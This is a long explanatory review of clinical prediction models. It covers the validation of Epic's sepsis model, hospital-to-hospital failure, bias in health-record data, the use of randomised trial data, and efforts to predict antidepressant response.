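Leaked orders explain only part of the last drop, because an earlier prediction is also harder when the record contains less. At the time of the first order, the typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, suggests that the harder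 task may explain more than half of the Epic model's drop.

The scoring method may have contributed too. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis often reached the cut-off within hours, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for more than three days. If scores from the whole stay counted for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score, which could push the AUC below 0.5.

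### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital retrains it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

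The new version also passed the test that the old one failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model typically crossed the alert threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. The finding that Epic's model only follows doctors no longer applies to hospitals that have switched. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

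One weakness of this test is that the model was already sending alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3) requires both, so the alerts could help create the cases the model predicted. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. Across 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States, the model's AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.94 and 0.85 for two other official definitions. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order.

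The AUC fell to 0.75 when only predictions made before the first lactate order were counted. But the model's average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis. Average precision tends to rise when more of the patients have the outcome, so this analysis probably covered sicker patients, and the lower AUC is weak evidence of a leak.

The AUC of 0.89 is also high in large part because many of the comparisons are easy. About 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore lies in separating people ill enough for a hospital bed from people who aren't, which emergency doctors already do.

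Results also depend on how researchers combine a patient's scores. Most studies take the highest score before sepsis begins, so one high score among hundreds counts as a success, although a nurse on the ward sees one score at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with counting every score separately, using the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 with the highest score and 0.62 with separate scores. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.83 for separate scores over the whole stay.

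False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged in the four health systems had sepsis.

A cut-off before the first order also can't remove doctors' decisions from the outcome label. Under Sepsis-3, a patient whom nobody treats for infection doesn't count as having sepsis, however ill they are, so the model learns to predict which patients doctors will treat.

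The timing of the label is another problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable average for all sepsis, but a model trained to predict the Sepsis-3 time may be predicting a time after treatment should have begun.

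Whether the model helps patients is still unknown. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit. The odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen without any drop in the number of deaths.

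### Why models fail at other hospitals

Models often lose accuracy at a new hospital, or over time at the original one. This problem dates to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model to link symptoms to diseases and it failed on patients from elsewhere.

Some causes are mistakes that a careful developer can avoid. The model may be overfitted, or its training data may include information that isn't available when a prediction is needed. The two hospitals may also define the outcome differently, as Epic and the Michigan researchers did, or use different codes for the same blood test.

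Diseases are more common in some places than others because populations differ in diet, age and genetics. This mainly affects calibration, and a developer can often correct it by adjusting the average risk. Hospitals also differ in how staff test patients and record data, and these differences are harder to correct because they change what an entry means.

Suppose doctors at one hospital order a 4 am blood count only for the 10% of patients they are worried about. Of these patients, 20% die, compared with 5% of the others, so the overall death rate is 6.5%. A second hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same death rate, but its staff test everyone's blood at 4 am so that the results are ready for the morning round. A model that learned the first hospital's pattern would predict a 20% risk of death for every patient at the second, about three times the actual rate, and could no longer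 use the time of the test to rank them by risk.

Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025), in *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, built 475 models from seven databases, including American insurance claims, American hospital records and German general practice records. The models predicted nine outcomes over one year, such as heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. The researchers then changed the group of patients, the codes that defined the outcome, or the database, and tested each model on the new data.

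Changing the patients or the codes made little difference to the AUC, but changing the database made it unstable. Calibration was unstable after any of the three changes. This extends the Dutch result on outcome codes to many more diseases and countries. Reps and colleagues tested the models across databases, not in clinical use, and a real clinic may differ from a database in further ways, such as when a doctor runs the model. They advise developers to test a model in the clinic where doctors will use it and to check its calibration there.

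Developers can make models work better across hospitals by training on many hospitals and keeping only the patterns that hold in all of them, but this discards useful information and usually reduces accuracy. They can also retrain the model at each hospital, as Epic now does. This probably helped the second version, though Epic changed the method at the same time and Wong and colleagues had no version without local retraining to compare it with. A retrained model also learns that hospital's habits, so it has to be retrained when they change.

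A third proposal is to split the model in two. The first part would estimate the patient's true condition from the local records, and each hospital would train its own. The second would predict the outcome from the true condition, and all hospitals could share it. However, training the first part requires some knowledge of the true condition, which records often lack.

### Models trained on whole records

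Most of the models so far were trained to predict a single outcome. Developers now also build foundation models, which first learn from entire records without a chosen outcome. They treat a patient's diagnoses, test results and prescriptions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and train the model to fill in hidden entries or predict the next one. They then adapt the model to particular tasks with much less data. One early example, Med-BERT, learned from the records of 28 million patients.

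Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, argues that training a foundation model on raw records risks building the records' biases into the model, which then passes them on to every task. These biases include informative missingness and diagnoses that staff record only for billing. Zheng proposes a design for a new kind of model but doesn't measure the effect of these biases.

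The way these models learn supports the concern. Many of the entries in a record are orders, codes and prescriptions, so a model that gets better at predicting the next entry must get better at predicting what doctors will do. More records make that prediction more accurate but, as the recording formula implies, they can't separate a rare disease from a rarely recorded one. The charges model of Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues learned from 42.9 million admissions, but its data still consisted of little besides doctors' behaviour.

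Scale may still help in other ways. A model that has seen many laboratory results could rely less on the fact that someone ordered the test. Researchers could check this by counting only the predictions a foundation model makes before doctors act, as Kamran and colleagues did with the sepsis model, or by comparing its predictions with measurements that everyone received. Zheng cites a review of 84 foundation models for medical records, which concluded that most evaluations used tasks that reveal little about the models' usefulness to health systems.

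Zheng proposes that a model should show doctors similar past patients and their outcomes instead of a single risk score. Doctors could then see whom the model was comparing their patient with. But those outcomes come from the same records, so a group with many undiagnosed cases would look healthier than it was. Zheng's design includes a check for biased records before training, and the design's success would depend on how many of them the check could find.

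### When clinicians' behaviour is the right signal

Agniel and colleagues regard the traces of doctors' behaviour as useful information rather than errors. A test ordered at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience, examination and worry, which the EMR may not record anywhere else. Radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why before they interpret it. A model that ignored doctors' behaviour would often be less accurate.

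For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model's accuracy comes from patients' disease or clinicians' behaviour. A hospital manager who needs to know how many beds will be free next week wants a forecast under usual care, which includes doctors' decisions. The charges model predicted long stays with an AUC of 0.82 from data that hospitals already collect for billing. Insurers that forecast costs also need predictions under usual care. Nobody relies on these forecasts to find what a doctor has missed, but they still need checking when doctors change their habits.

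Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest comparing a model of doctors' behaviour with a model of the patient's body. Suppose a patient has a scan for a blood clot in the lungs. If the doctor's next actions imply low risk but a model that reads the scan predicts high risk, either the scan model is wrong or the doctor has overlooked something, and someone should look again.

The defence fails when a decision based on the model would change the care that produced the data. In 1997, researchers built a model to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, hoping to identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. Another team showed in 2015 that, in such data, patients who also had asthma appeared to be at lower risk because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. The low risk was a correct forecast of deaths under usual care,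 but using it to send people with asthma and pneumonia home could have killed them, because they would no longer have received the intensive care that kept their risk low.

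## The argument for training on trial data, and its limits

In the pneumonia data, doctors had decided which patients went to intensive care, so nobody could tell from the records how patients with asthma would have fared without it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random, which Pajouheshnia and colleagues count among the advantages of building prediction models on trial data. They argue that trial data are also more complete than most medical records, that staff measure outcomes in the same way for everyone, and that a written protocol describes each measurement.

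The data also exist already. Researchers published nearly 25,000 trials of treatments in 2018 alone, and few of their datasets are used again. Some well-known models come from trial data. The TIMI risk score, for patients with unstable angina or certain heart attacks, came from 1,957 participants in two trials. S2TOP-BLEED, which estimates the risk of major bleeding in people who take clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, came from 43,112 participants in six.

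### Complete data, and the people who drop out

Trial teams work hard to collect complete data, and committees track missing values while there is still time to request them. Staff also record what happens after treatment starts, such as a switch to another drug. Observational databases often lack this information for some patients.

But participants can leave a trial, and their final outcome is then as unknown as that of a patient who stops visiting a clinic. *Participant and trial characteristics reported in predictive analyses of trial attrition* (McChrystal, Lees and colleagues, 2025) reports that publicly funded trials typically lose up to 12% of their participants, and that some trials have lost 70%. The rate varies widely by condition. In the reviews the paper covers, it averaged 10% in 559 trials of orthopaedic surgery, 33% in 24 trials of obesity treatments and 37% in 167 trials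 for schizophrenia.

Many people drop out of depression trials too. *Control Group Outcomes in Trials of Psilocybin, SSRIs, or Esketamine for Depression* (Hieronymus, López and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 trials of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, and found that 32% of participants on the drug and 35% on placebo dropped out. The dropout rate in the placebo group was 62% in one trial and only 6% in another. Most of these trials date from the 1980s and 1990s, and older trials generally had higher dropout rates.

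Many trial teams used to fill these gaps with "last observation carried forward", which takes a participant's last known value as the final one. Suppose a depression trial lasts six weeks and counts participants as responding if their symptom score falls by at least half. One participant starts at 30, reaches 20 in week two and leaves. Their final score is recorded as 20, so they count as not responding, even if their score would have reached 12 by week six. Another starts at 30, reaches 14 in week two, then leaves and relapses, but still counts as responding.

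*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out that it is rarely valid to assume nothing changes after people leave a trial. The method also treats a guess as if it were a measurement. In a prediction model, it makes the outcome label depend partly on how long each person stayed, so a characteristic that makes people leave early, such as sensitivity to side effects, could look like a cause of poor response.

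There are better ways to handle dropout, and a trial's fixed visits help with them. A mixed model, for example, uses all of a participant's scores from before they left to estimate how they would have continued. It gives correct results if the missing scores are missing at random, meaning that people who left would have gone on like people with similar scores who stayed. That assumption is easier to defend with scores from weeks one, two and three than with scores from whatever visits a patient chose to make.

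Trials also seem to keep people on treatment longer than ordinary care does. *Real-world effects of antidepressants for depressive disorder in primary care* found that 38.6% of 673,177 British patients with depression had stopped their antidepressant within two months, compared with an average of 26% in 522 trials. Some of the British patients may have stopped because they felt better.

Dropout can also undo the random allocation. If side effects drive people out of the drug group while lack of improvement drives others out of the placebo group, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer alike.

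### Measuring better than the clinic does

Precise outcome measurements help a model because they bring its training labels closer to the truth, but training on precisely measured predictors can make the model less accurate in the clinic, where the same predictors may be measured less precisely.

Suppose trial nurses measure each patient's usual blood pressure almost exactly by averaging several readings taken after a rest. These usual pressures average 130, with a standard deviation of 15. A clinic takes only one reading, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Real differences between patients then account for 15² / (15² + 10²), or 69%, of the variance in clinic readings. A clinic reading of 160 is 30 points above average, but on average only 69% of that excess is real, so the patient's usual pressure is probably about 151.

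A model trained on the trial would treat this patient as someone with a pressure of 160 and overestimate the risk. It would underestimate the risk of patients with low readings for the same reason. If blood pressure were the only predictor, the calibration slope would be about 0.7. A model trained on clinic readings would have learned a smaller weight for blood pressure, which suits those readings. This is the best argument for training on the kind of predictor data that doctors will use.

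Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied what happens when researchers build a model with one way of measuring and test it with another. The problem is harder to spot when they build and test the model with the same careful measurements and only the clinic's differ, because external validation then doesn't reveal it. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose estimating the loss in performance in advance by simulating the measurements a clinic would make. They illustrate the method with a model that uses body mass index to predict diabetes over six years.

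Pooling studies doesn't remove the problem, because the studies also differ from each other. In one pooled data set, laboratories had used different methods for D-dimer, a blood test that helps doctors rule out clots. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* reports that, as a result, the test's weight in the model varied substantially between the groups of patients.

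A trial may also collect predictors that ordinary clinics don't, such as a long questionnaire or a scan. Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise leaving these out unless clinics are likely to start collecting them. A developer can read in the trial protocol how and when staff took each measurement, and drop the ones that don't fit ordinary practice. EMR data rarely come with such a description.

### Outcomes that come too soon

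Doctors often want to know a patient's risk over many years. QRISK3 predicts ten years ahead, but few trials follow people for that long. All 11 of the SSRI trials measured depression after six weeks, but many patients need to know whether they will still be well in a year.

To save time and money, trials also use surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A diabetes trial may measure blood sugar instead of waiting for kidney failure or blindness. A model trained on such a trial predicts blood sugar, and its predictions are useful only to the extent that blood sugar is linked to those later complications.

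Pajouheshnia and colleagues accept that a model of short-term outcomes can still help doctors, but they advise against using short-term data to test a model meant to predict long-term outcomes. EMR data have a clear advantage here, since a general practice may hold decades of entries on the same person.

### Why doctors' reasons for treating matter

Doctors often consult a prediction model to learn what will happen to a patient if they don't provide treatment. Records of untreated patients can be misleading here, because doctors usually had a reason for not treating those patients. Researchers call this error confounding by indication.

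Suppose 500 patients have a severe form of a heart condition and another 500 have a mild form. Without a certain drug, 40% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones would die. The drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a fifth, to 32% and 8%. Doctors give it to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. A trial that randomly assigned half the patients to the drug would give it to about 250 of each.

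| Who decides | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 136 of 500 (27%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
| Chance | 100 of 500 (20%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

In the records, a drug that lowers the risk of death appears to raise it. A model built on the untreated patients would also estimate the average risk without the drug at 16%, when it is really 25%. If the EMR lists severity, a developer can get the right answer by comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity. If it doesn't, adding more patients won't correct the error.

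With trial data, a developer can build the model on the control group alone. They can also use both groups and include treatment as a predictor, with interaction terms that let the benefit vary with characteristics such as age. The control group has to resemble ordinary patients, though, and people who take a placebo under close observation may not.

### Trying to recover trial results from records

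Researchers have tried to solve the problem with better statistics. In target trial emulation, they write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, then apply its entry rules, starting date and follow-up to existing records. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, tested this at Oxford on two drugs for people whose hearts pump too weakly. Trials had already shown that beta-blockers reduce deaths in these patients and that digoxin neither raises nor lowers them.

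The researchers used British general practice records from 2010 to 2015, linked to hospital and death records. Each month, they compared patients who started the drug with eligible patients who didn't, and counted deaths over the next two years. The beta-blocker comparison had 417,330 entries and the digoxin comparison had 1,678,203, probably from far fewer people, since the same person could qualify in several months.

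Fan and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the groups in four ways. Matching paired each patient who started the drug with a similar patient who didn't. Weighting gave more influence to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation combined a model of who gets the drug with a model of who dies, a method that gives a correct estimate if either model is correct. These three methods used 39 characteristics, such as age, other diseases and current drugs. The fourth was a deep-learning model that used each patient's whole record up to the starting date.

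| Method | Beta-blockers: relative risk of death | Digoxin: relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Deep learning | 1.16 | 1.44 |

A figure below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug. None of the methods found the benefit of beta-blockers, and all of them made digoxin look harmful. The deep-learning model predicted who would get each drug better than the standard method did, so it had found extra information in the records, but its estimates were no closer to the trial results.

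The team also ran a simulation that kept the real patients' characteristics but used invented treatments and deaths. Five chronic conditions affected both, and the drug's true relative risk was 0.61. With all five conditions available, the four methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. When the team hid two of the conditions, weighting gave 0.78. The deep-learning estimate stayed at 0.64 because the model still had the full records, which included both conditions.

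In a summary from the University of Oxford, Shishir Rao, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that "you cannot compute your way to information that was never recorded". The study supports this but doesn't quite prove it. The simulated problem was one the methods could solve, so their success shows that they work as designed, but not that missing information caused their failure on real records. Missing information is still a likely cause. More than 95% of patients had no entry for the standard grade of how much heart failure limits daily life, which surely influences what doctors prescribe, and 58% of the beta-blocker entries had no heart rate.

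Differences between the patients could also have contributed. The digoxin trial enrolled people with a normal heart rhythm, whereas 87% of patients in the records who started digoxin had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. But Fan and colleagues analysed patients with and without atrial fibrillation separately, and digoxin looked harmful in both groups.

Records do better on other questions. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they copied. On average, the emulations neither overestimated nor underestimated the effects. The difference was small enough to be due to chance in 79% of all pairs, and in 87% of the 62 pairs where the emulation copied the trial's design most closely. If both kinds of study measured exactly the same effect, the figure should be about 95%.

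The close copies typically compared the drug with a similar drug rather than with no treatment, and used an outcome that databases record reliably. Doctors choosing between two similar drugs have fewer reasons to give one of them to sicker patients. The heart failure study used a reliable outcome, death, but compared treatment with no treatment, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is the harder case.

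The 106 pairs are limited evidence about EMRs, because only 11 used EMRs or similar routine data alone, while 50 used insurance claims. Every trial had already reported its result, so researchers knew the answer they were trying to reproduce and may not have published failures. The comparisons also concerned average effects. They did not test how the effect varies between patients, which a model has to learn to predict who will benefit.

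### Who takes part, and what taking part does

Many trials leave out frail patients, whose treatment is often the hardest to decide. The digoxin trial, for example, set no upper age limit, but few of its participants were over 80, while many heart failure patients in ordinary care are. A model trained on such a trial can estimate an 88-year-old's risk only by assuming that age, blood pressure and the other predictors are related to risk as they were in younger and healthier people.

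People who agree to take part also differ from people who decline, and people who finish differ from people who leave. If a trial also uses only university hospitals with experienced specialists, its patients may do better than similar patients elsewhere, and a model trained on their data will then underestimate risk at other hospitals.

Taking part in a trial can change the outcome. Participants may behave differently because they know someone is studying them, and staff who follow a strict protocol may notice complications earlier. Participants may also report feeling better because they expect to. Hieronymus and colleagues found that 33% of people on placebo and 46% of people on the drug in the SSRI trials responded, meaning their depression score fell by at least half.

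If 46 of 100 people respond on the drug and 33 would have responded on placebo, a model trained only on the drug group to predict response will mostly learn who was going to improve anyway. A trial's placebo group lets a developer separate the drug's effect from that improvement, which EMR data don't allow. But placebo response ranged from 17% to 57% across the SSRI trials, so a model calibrated on one trial's placebo group could be far off in another trial, let alone in a clinic.

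### Too few people

Trial organisers choose a sample size large enough to detect the treatment's average effect, not to build a prediction model. The ADVANCE model, for cardiovascular risk in people with type 2 diabetes, had data on 7,168 trial participants, of whom 473 had the outcome, while QRISK3 had data on 7.89 million people. Even testing a finished model requires at least several hundred participants with the outcome.

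The shortage is worse for models of who benefits from treatment. Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants, half of them women. To find out whether the drug works better in women, researchers estimate its effect separately in women and men. Each estimate uses half the participants, so it has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. The trial would need 4,000 participants to measure that difference as precisely as it measures the average effect with 1,000.

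Researchers often claim such differences from smaller samples. According to CONSORT's guidance, many of these claims lack proper statistical support, and later studies seldom confirm them. A machine-learning model that searches dozens of predictors for signs of benefit has many chances to find differences that later studies won't confirm.

Combining trials provides data on more patients. IMPACT, which predicts outcomes after brain injury, used eight trials and three observational studies with 8,509 patients in total, while the largest single study had only 1,574. Its developers could also check how well the model worked from one study to another, which a single trial doesn't allow.

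### Deciding whether a trial's data will do

Pajouheshnia and colleagues turn these limits into a checklist for researchers who already have access to a trial's data. Consent is the only absolute requirement. Participants agreed to a treatment trial, and their consent forms may not cover other research.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did participants consent to this use, or did an ethics board waive consent? | Do not use the data. |
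| Did enough participants have the outcome? | Building a model may need special methods or be impossible, and a test may not be reliable. |
| Did the trial measure an outcome that matters to patients, over a long enough period? | The data may be unsuitable. |
| Did staff measure the predictors as an ordinary clinic would? | The data may be unsuitable. |
| Do the participants resemble the patients the model is for? | The data may be unsuitable for building a model, but can still serve to test one if researchers report the limitation. |
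| Do the trial's hospitals or clinics resemble those that will use the model? | The same applies. |
| Is it unlikely that taking part changed participants' outlook, apart from the treatment? | The data may be unsuitable if the effect was strong. |

They admit that the final decision is largely subjective, because the checklist has no scores or cut-offs. The checklist also doesn't compare the trial with other sources of data, though a developer usually has to choose between a trial and a database of records. A trial that fails two of the checklist's questions may still be better than records that lack the outcome.

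### Getting hold of the data

Researchers can request data on individual participants through several platforms. The largest with recent figures is Vivli, a non-profit that listed 8,711 studies with 6.37 million participants from 59 contributors as of 1 October 2026 (Vivli, 2026). Researchers had submitted 2,233 requests, of which Vivli had approved 1,054 and denied 281, and researchers had withdrawn 865. The shared data had led to 646 publications.

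ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com gives access to data from drug companies' trials. In 2017, it covered more than 3,460 trials from 13 companies, according to *CSDR Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2017). A third route is the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which reviews requests for companies' trial data, including Johnson & Johnson's.

National borders can complicate access to trial data. Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes new US Department of Justice guidance on sharing Americans' sensitive data in bulk with certain countries, and announces a new Vivli organisation in Amsterdam to support sharing across borders.

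### Trials that take their outcomes from medical records

Some trials now assign treatment at random but take outcomes from EMRs instead of scheduled visits. This is cheaper and lets them include ordinary patients and follow them for years, which eases several of the problems above. But the data then depend again on the probability that an outcome is recorded.

Suppose that in a trial, 20% of people on a drug and 25% on placebo have a heart attack, and that the EMR captures 60% of the heart attacks in each group. The recorded rates are 12% and 15%. Their ratio is still 0.8, so the trial estimates the drug's relative effect correctly. A prediction model trained on the same data would learn risks that are 40% too low.

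If side effects send people on the drug to the doctor more often, the EMR might capture 75% of their heart attacks. The recorded rate would then be 15% in both groups, and the drug would appear to have no effect on heart attacks. A developer who wants measured outcomes therefore needs to check the protocol to see where the outcomes came from, because random allocation doesn't guarantee that they were measured.

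## One question, two data sources: predicting response to antidepressants

Some developers have used medical records to predict which antidepressant will help a patient, and others have used trial data, so the two sources can be compared on the same problem. Doctors choose from more than 20 antidepressants, and only about a third of patients recover on the first one they try. A drug can take four to twelve weeks to show an effect, so a patient who needs three attempts may be ill for more than half a year.

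### What recovery means in depression

Researchers measure recovery from depression with symptom scales because no blood test shows it. For the Hamilton scale, the most common one in this research, a rater interviews the patient, scores symptoms such as low mood, guilt and poor sleep, and adds up the points. Trials usually count patients as in remission, or nearly free of symptoms, if they score below 8 on this scale, and as responding if their score has fallen by at least half. The MADRS is a similar rating scale, and the PHQ-9 is a short questionnaire that patients fill in themselves.

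Few EMRs contain such scores at regular intervals. *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records* (Sheu, Magdamo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which billing codes identified remission with an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Jeong and colleagues could check diagnoses against blood tests that everyone had taken, but nobody can go back and measure how depressed a patient was in 2015. Developers who use records therefore need a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for recovery.

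### Ninety days on the same drug

Hughes, Pradier and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability*, used continued prescription as a sign that an antidepressant was working, because doctors and patients tend to continue a drug that works and stop one that doesn't. They counted treatment as stable if a patient kept getting the same antidepressant for at least 90 days, with enough pills to cover at least 80% of that time. Of 81,630 adults with depression at two hospital networks, 55,303 (68%) reached a stable treatment at some point.

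The label is wrong for patients who keep renewing a prescription that isn't helping, perhaps because nobody has reviewed it, and for patients who feel better and stop early. The record often doesn't show why a patient stopped, because patients don't always explain. In *Persistence and compliance to antidepressant treatment in patients with depression*, 159 of the 252 patients who stopped their first antidepressant (63%) did so without consulting their doctor.

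The models predicted stable treatment with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66, and did about as well at the second hospital network as at the one that supplied their training data. But models for particular drugs did no better than a general model of who would stay on any antidepressant. A doctor could use them to predict which patients were likely to have trouble finding a lasting treatment, but not to choose which drug to prescribe.

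The general model may still be useful. The quarter of patients with the best predicted outlook needed an average of 0.7 further drug changes to reach a stable treatment, compared with 1.8 for the quarter with the worst. A clinic could use these predictions to decide whom to follow up more closely, and for that purpose continued prescription is a reasonable outcome to predict in its own right.

### Ten weeks without a change

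*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that recommends antidepressants. Its prediction models were trained on 466,752 courses of antidepressants from 58,446 All of Us participants with depression. A course counted as a success if the patient took the drug for at least ten weeks without switching to another antidepressant or adding one.

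Alemi, Aljuaid and colleagues (2021) had tested a similar rule against measured symptoms in *A surrogate measure for patient reported symptom remission in administrative data*. They used STAR*D, a large American trial in which patients tried a sequence of treatments for depression. The trial recorded both patients' drugs and their Hamilton scores, so the researchers could compare each pattern of drug use with the change in symptoms. They counted a fall of at least half in the score as remission, although in trials this is usually called a response.

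A switch or an added drug was a very reliable sign of failure. Only 3 of 604 treatment periods with an added drug ended in remission, and almost none of those with a switch did. But the absence of a change meant little. Patients who neither switched nor added a drug had almost the same odds of remission as patients in general. The length of treatment was more informative:

| Time on the drug | Treatment periods | Ended in remission |
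|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 632 | 11% |
| 9 weeks | 873 | 24% |
| 12 weeks | 1,625 | 63% |
| 14 weeks | 1,364 | 56% |

A ten-week rule would count the patients in the last two rows as successes, but 40% of them had not halved their symptoms. It would count everyone in the first two rows as failures, including 284 people who had halved their symptoms. The true error rate among the apparent successes is probably somewhat lower, because the rule also excludes people who switched or added a drug, and the table does not.

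Alemi and colleagues combined the length of treatment with the dose, any changes and the number of earlier antidepressants, and identified remission with an AUC of 0.93 in 350 held-out treatment periods. This strongly supports using such a proxy for remission, but the doctors in STAR*D followed dosing guides and knew that researchers were watching their results. In ordinary care, a patient may stay on a drug because the next appointment is months away, or switch because an insurer stops covering it.

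Alemi and colleagues' proposed rule also required an adequate dose, because patients on too low a dose were about five times less likely to recover. Shawon and colleagues' definition has no dose requirement. They acknowledge that their measure depends on insurance coverage, doctors' reluctance to change a prescription and barriers to follow-up, and that it does not capture remission.

*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (2025) describes models that predict response to 15 antidepressants from patients' diagnoses, drugs, procedures and earlier antidepressant treatment. Their AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 in cross-validation. The model for amitriptyline had one of the highest AUCs, 0.78, but at the cut-off its developers used, it identified only 21% of the patients who responded.

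### Labels from doctors' notes

Doctors often write in a note how a patient is feeling, even when they don't record a score. *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records* (Sheu, Magdamo and colleagues, 2023) used these notes to label 17,556 patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. All had started an antidepressant with a non-psychiatrist doctor.

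A psychiatrist read notes written four to twelve weeks after the first prescription for 3,600 patients and decided whether they showed improvement. A language model trained on these decisions then labelled the other 13,956 patients. Its labels matched the psychiatrist's 79% of the time, so if it was as accurate on the rest, about 2,900 of those labels were wrong.

The larger problem is that the psychiatrist had to put patients whose notes did not mention mood in the group with no evidence of improvement, together with patients who were still depressed. For example, a woman might feel much better after eight weeks and see her doctor about a sore knee. If the note covers only the knee, she is labeled as not having responded to her antidepressant.

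About 70% of patients who started an antidepressant had no note from weeks four to twelve, so the researchers excluded them. If people who feel better are less likely to return, the remaining patients will look less responsive than patients in general. The researchers warn that the model may do worse for people who are not seen in that window, and a doctor writing a first prescription can't know who those people will be.

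The models predicted documented improvement with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.74, measured against the psychiatrist's own labels for 600 patients. The extra 13,956 labels added little. A simple regression model had an AUC of 0.73 with or without them, although they helped one of the neural networks.

In the study by Sheu and colleagues, half of the test patients improved, compared with 71% of those for whom the model predicted improvement. The researchers treat the difference as a sign of what doctors could achieve with the model, but the model only identified patients with better prospects, and nobody's treatment changed.

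To compare drugs, the model also has to separate the effect of a drug from the reasons doctors chose it. Patients who started mirtazapine were 60 years old on average and had 33 other medications on record, compared with 50 years and 21 medications for patients on SSRIs. The researchers included many such facts as predictors, but this accounts only for the reasons that were recorded.

Language models have since become better at extracting information from notes. In the 2026 study, the best of eight models reproduced the psychiatrist's judgement with an AUC of 0.84. But that study also counted patients with no information about mood in their notes as having no evidence of improvement, and a better model cannot recover information that was never recorded.

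### Why the AID-ME developers chose trials

Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, used clinical trial data instead. Their model estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of eight common antidepressants and two combinations. They built it for use in a separate clinical trial called AID-ME (Artificial Intelligence in Depression – Medication Enhancement).

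Their main reason for using trial data was that trials have clear clinical outcomes. They also wanted fewer missing values and wanted to avoid patterns that come from unequal access to care and from doctors' habits, which change over time. Trial entry criteria are also published, so a developer can see at least some of the ways participants differ from other patients.

The team considered 57 studies from 1991 to 2016 and kept 22 that lasted 6 to 14 weeks. Two drug companies, the US National Institute of Mental Health and academic researchers supplied the data. The team excluded people with mild depression, people on doses below the guideline minimum and people on placebo, and dropped treatments with fewer than 100 patients. Of the remaining 9,042 participants, 43% reached remission.

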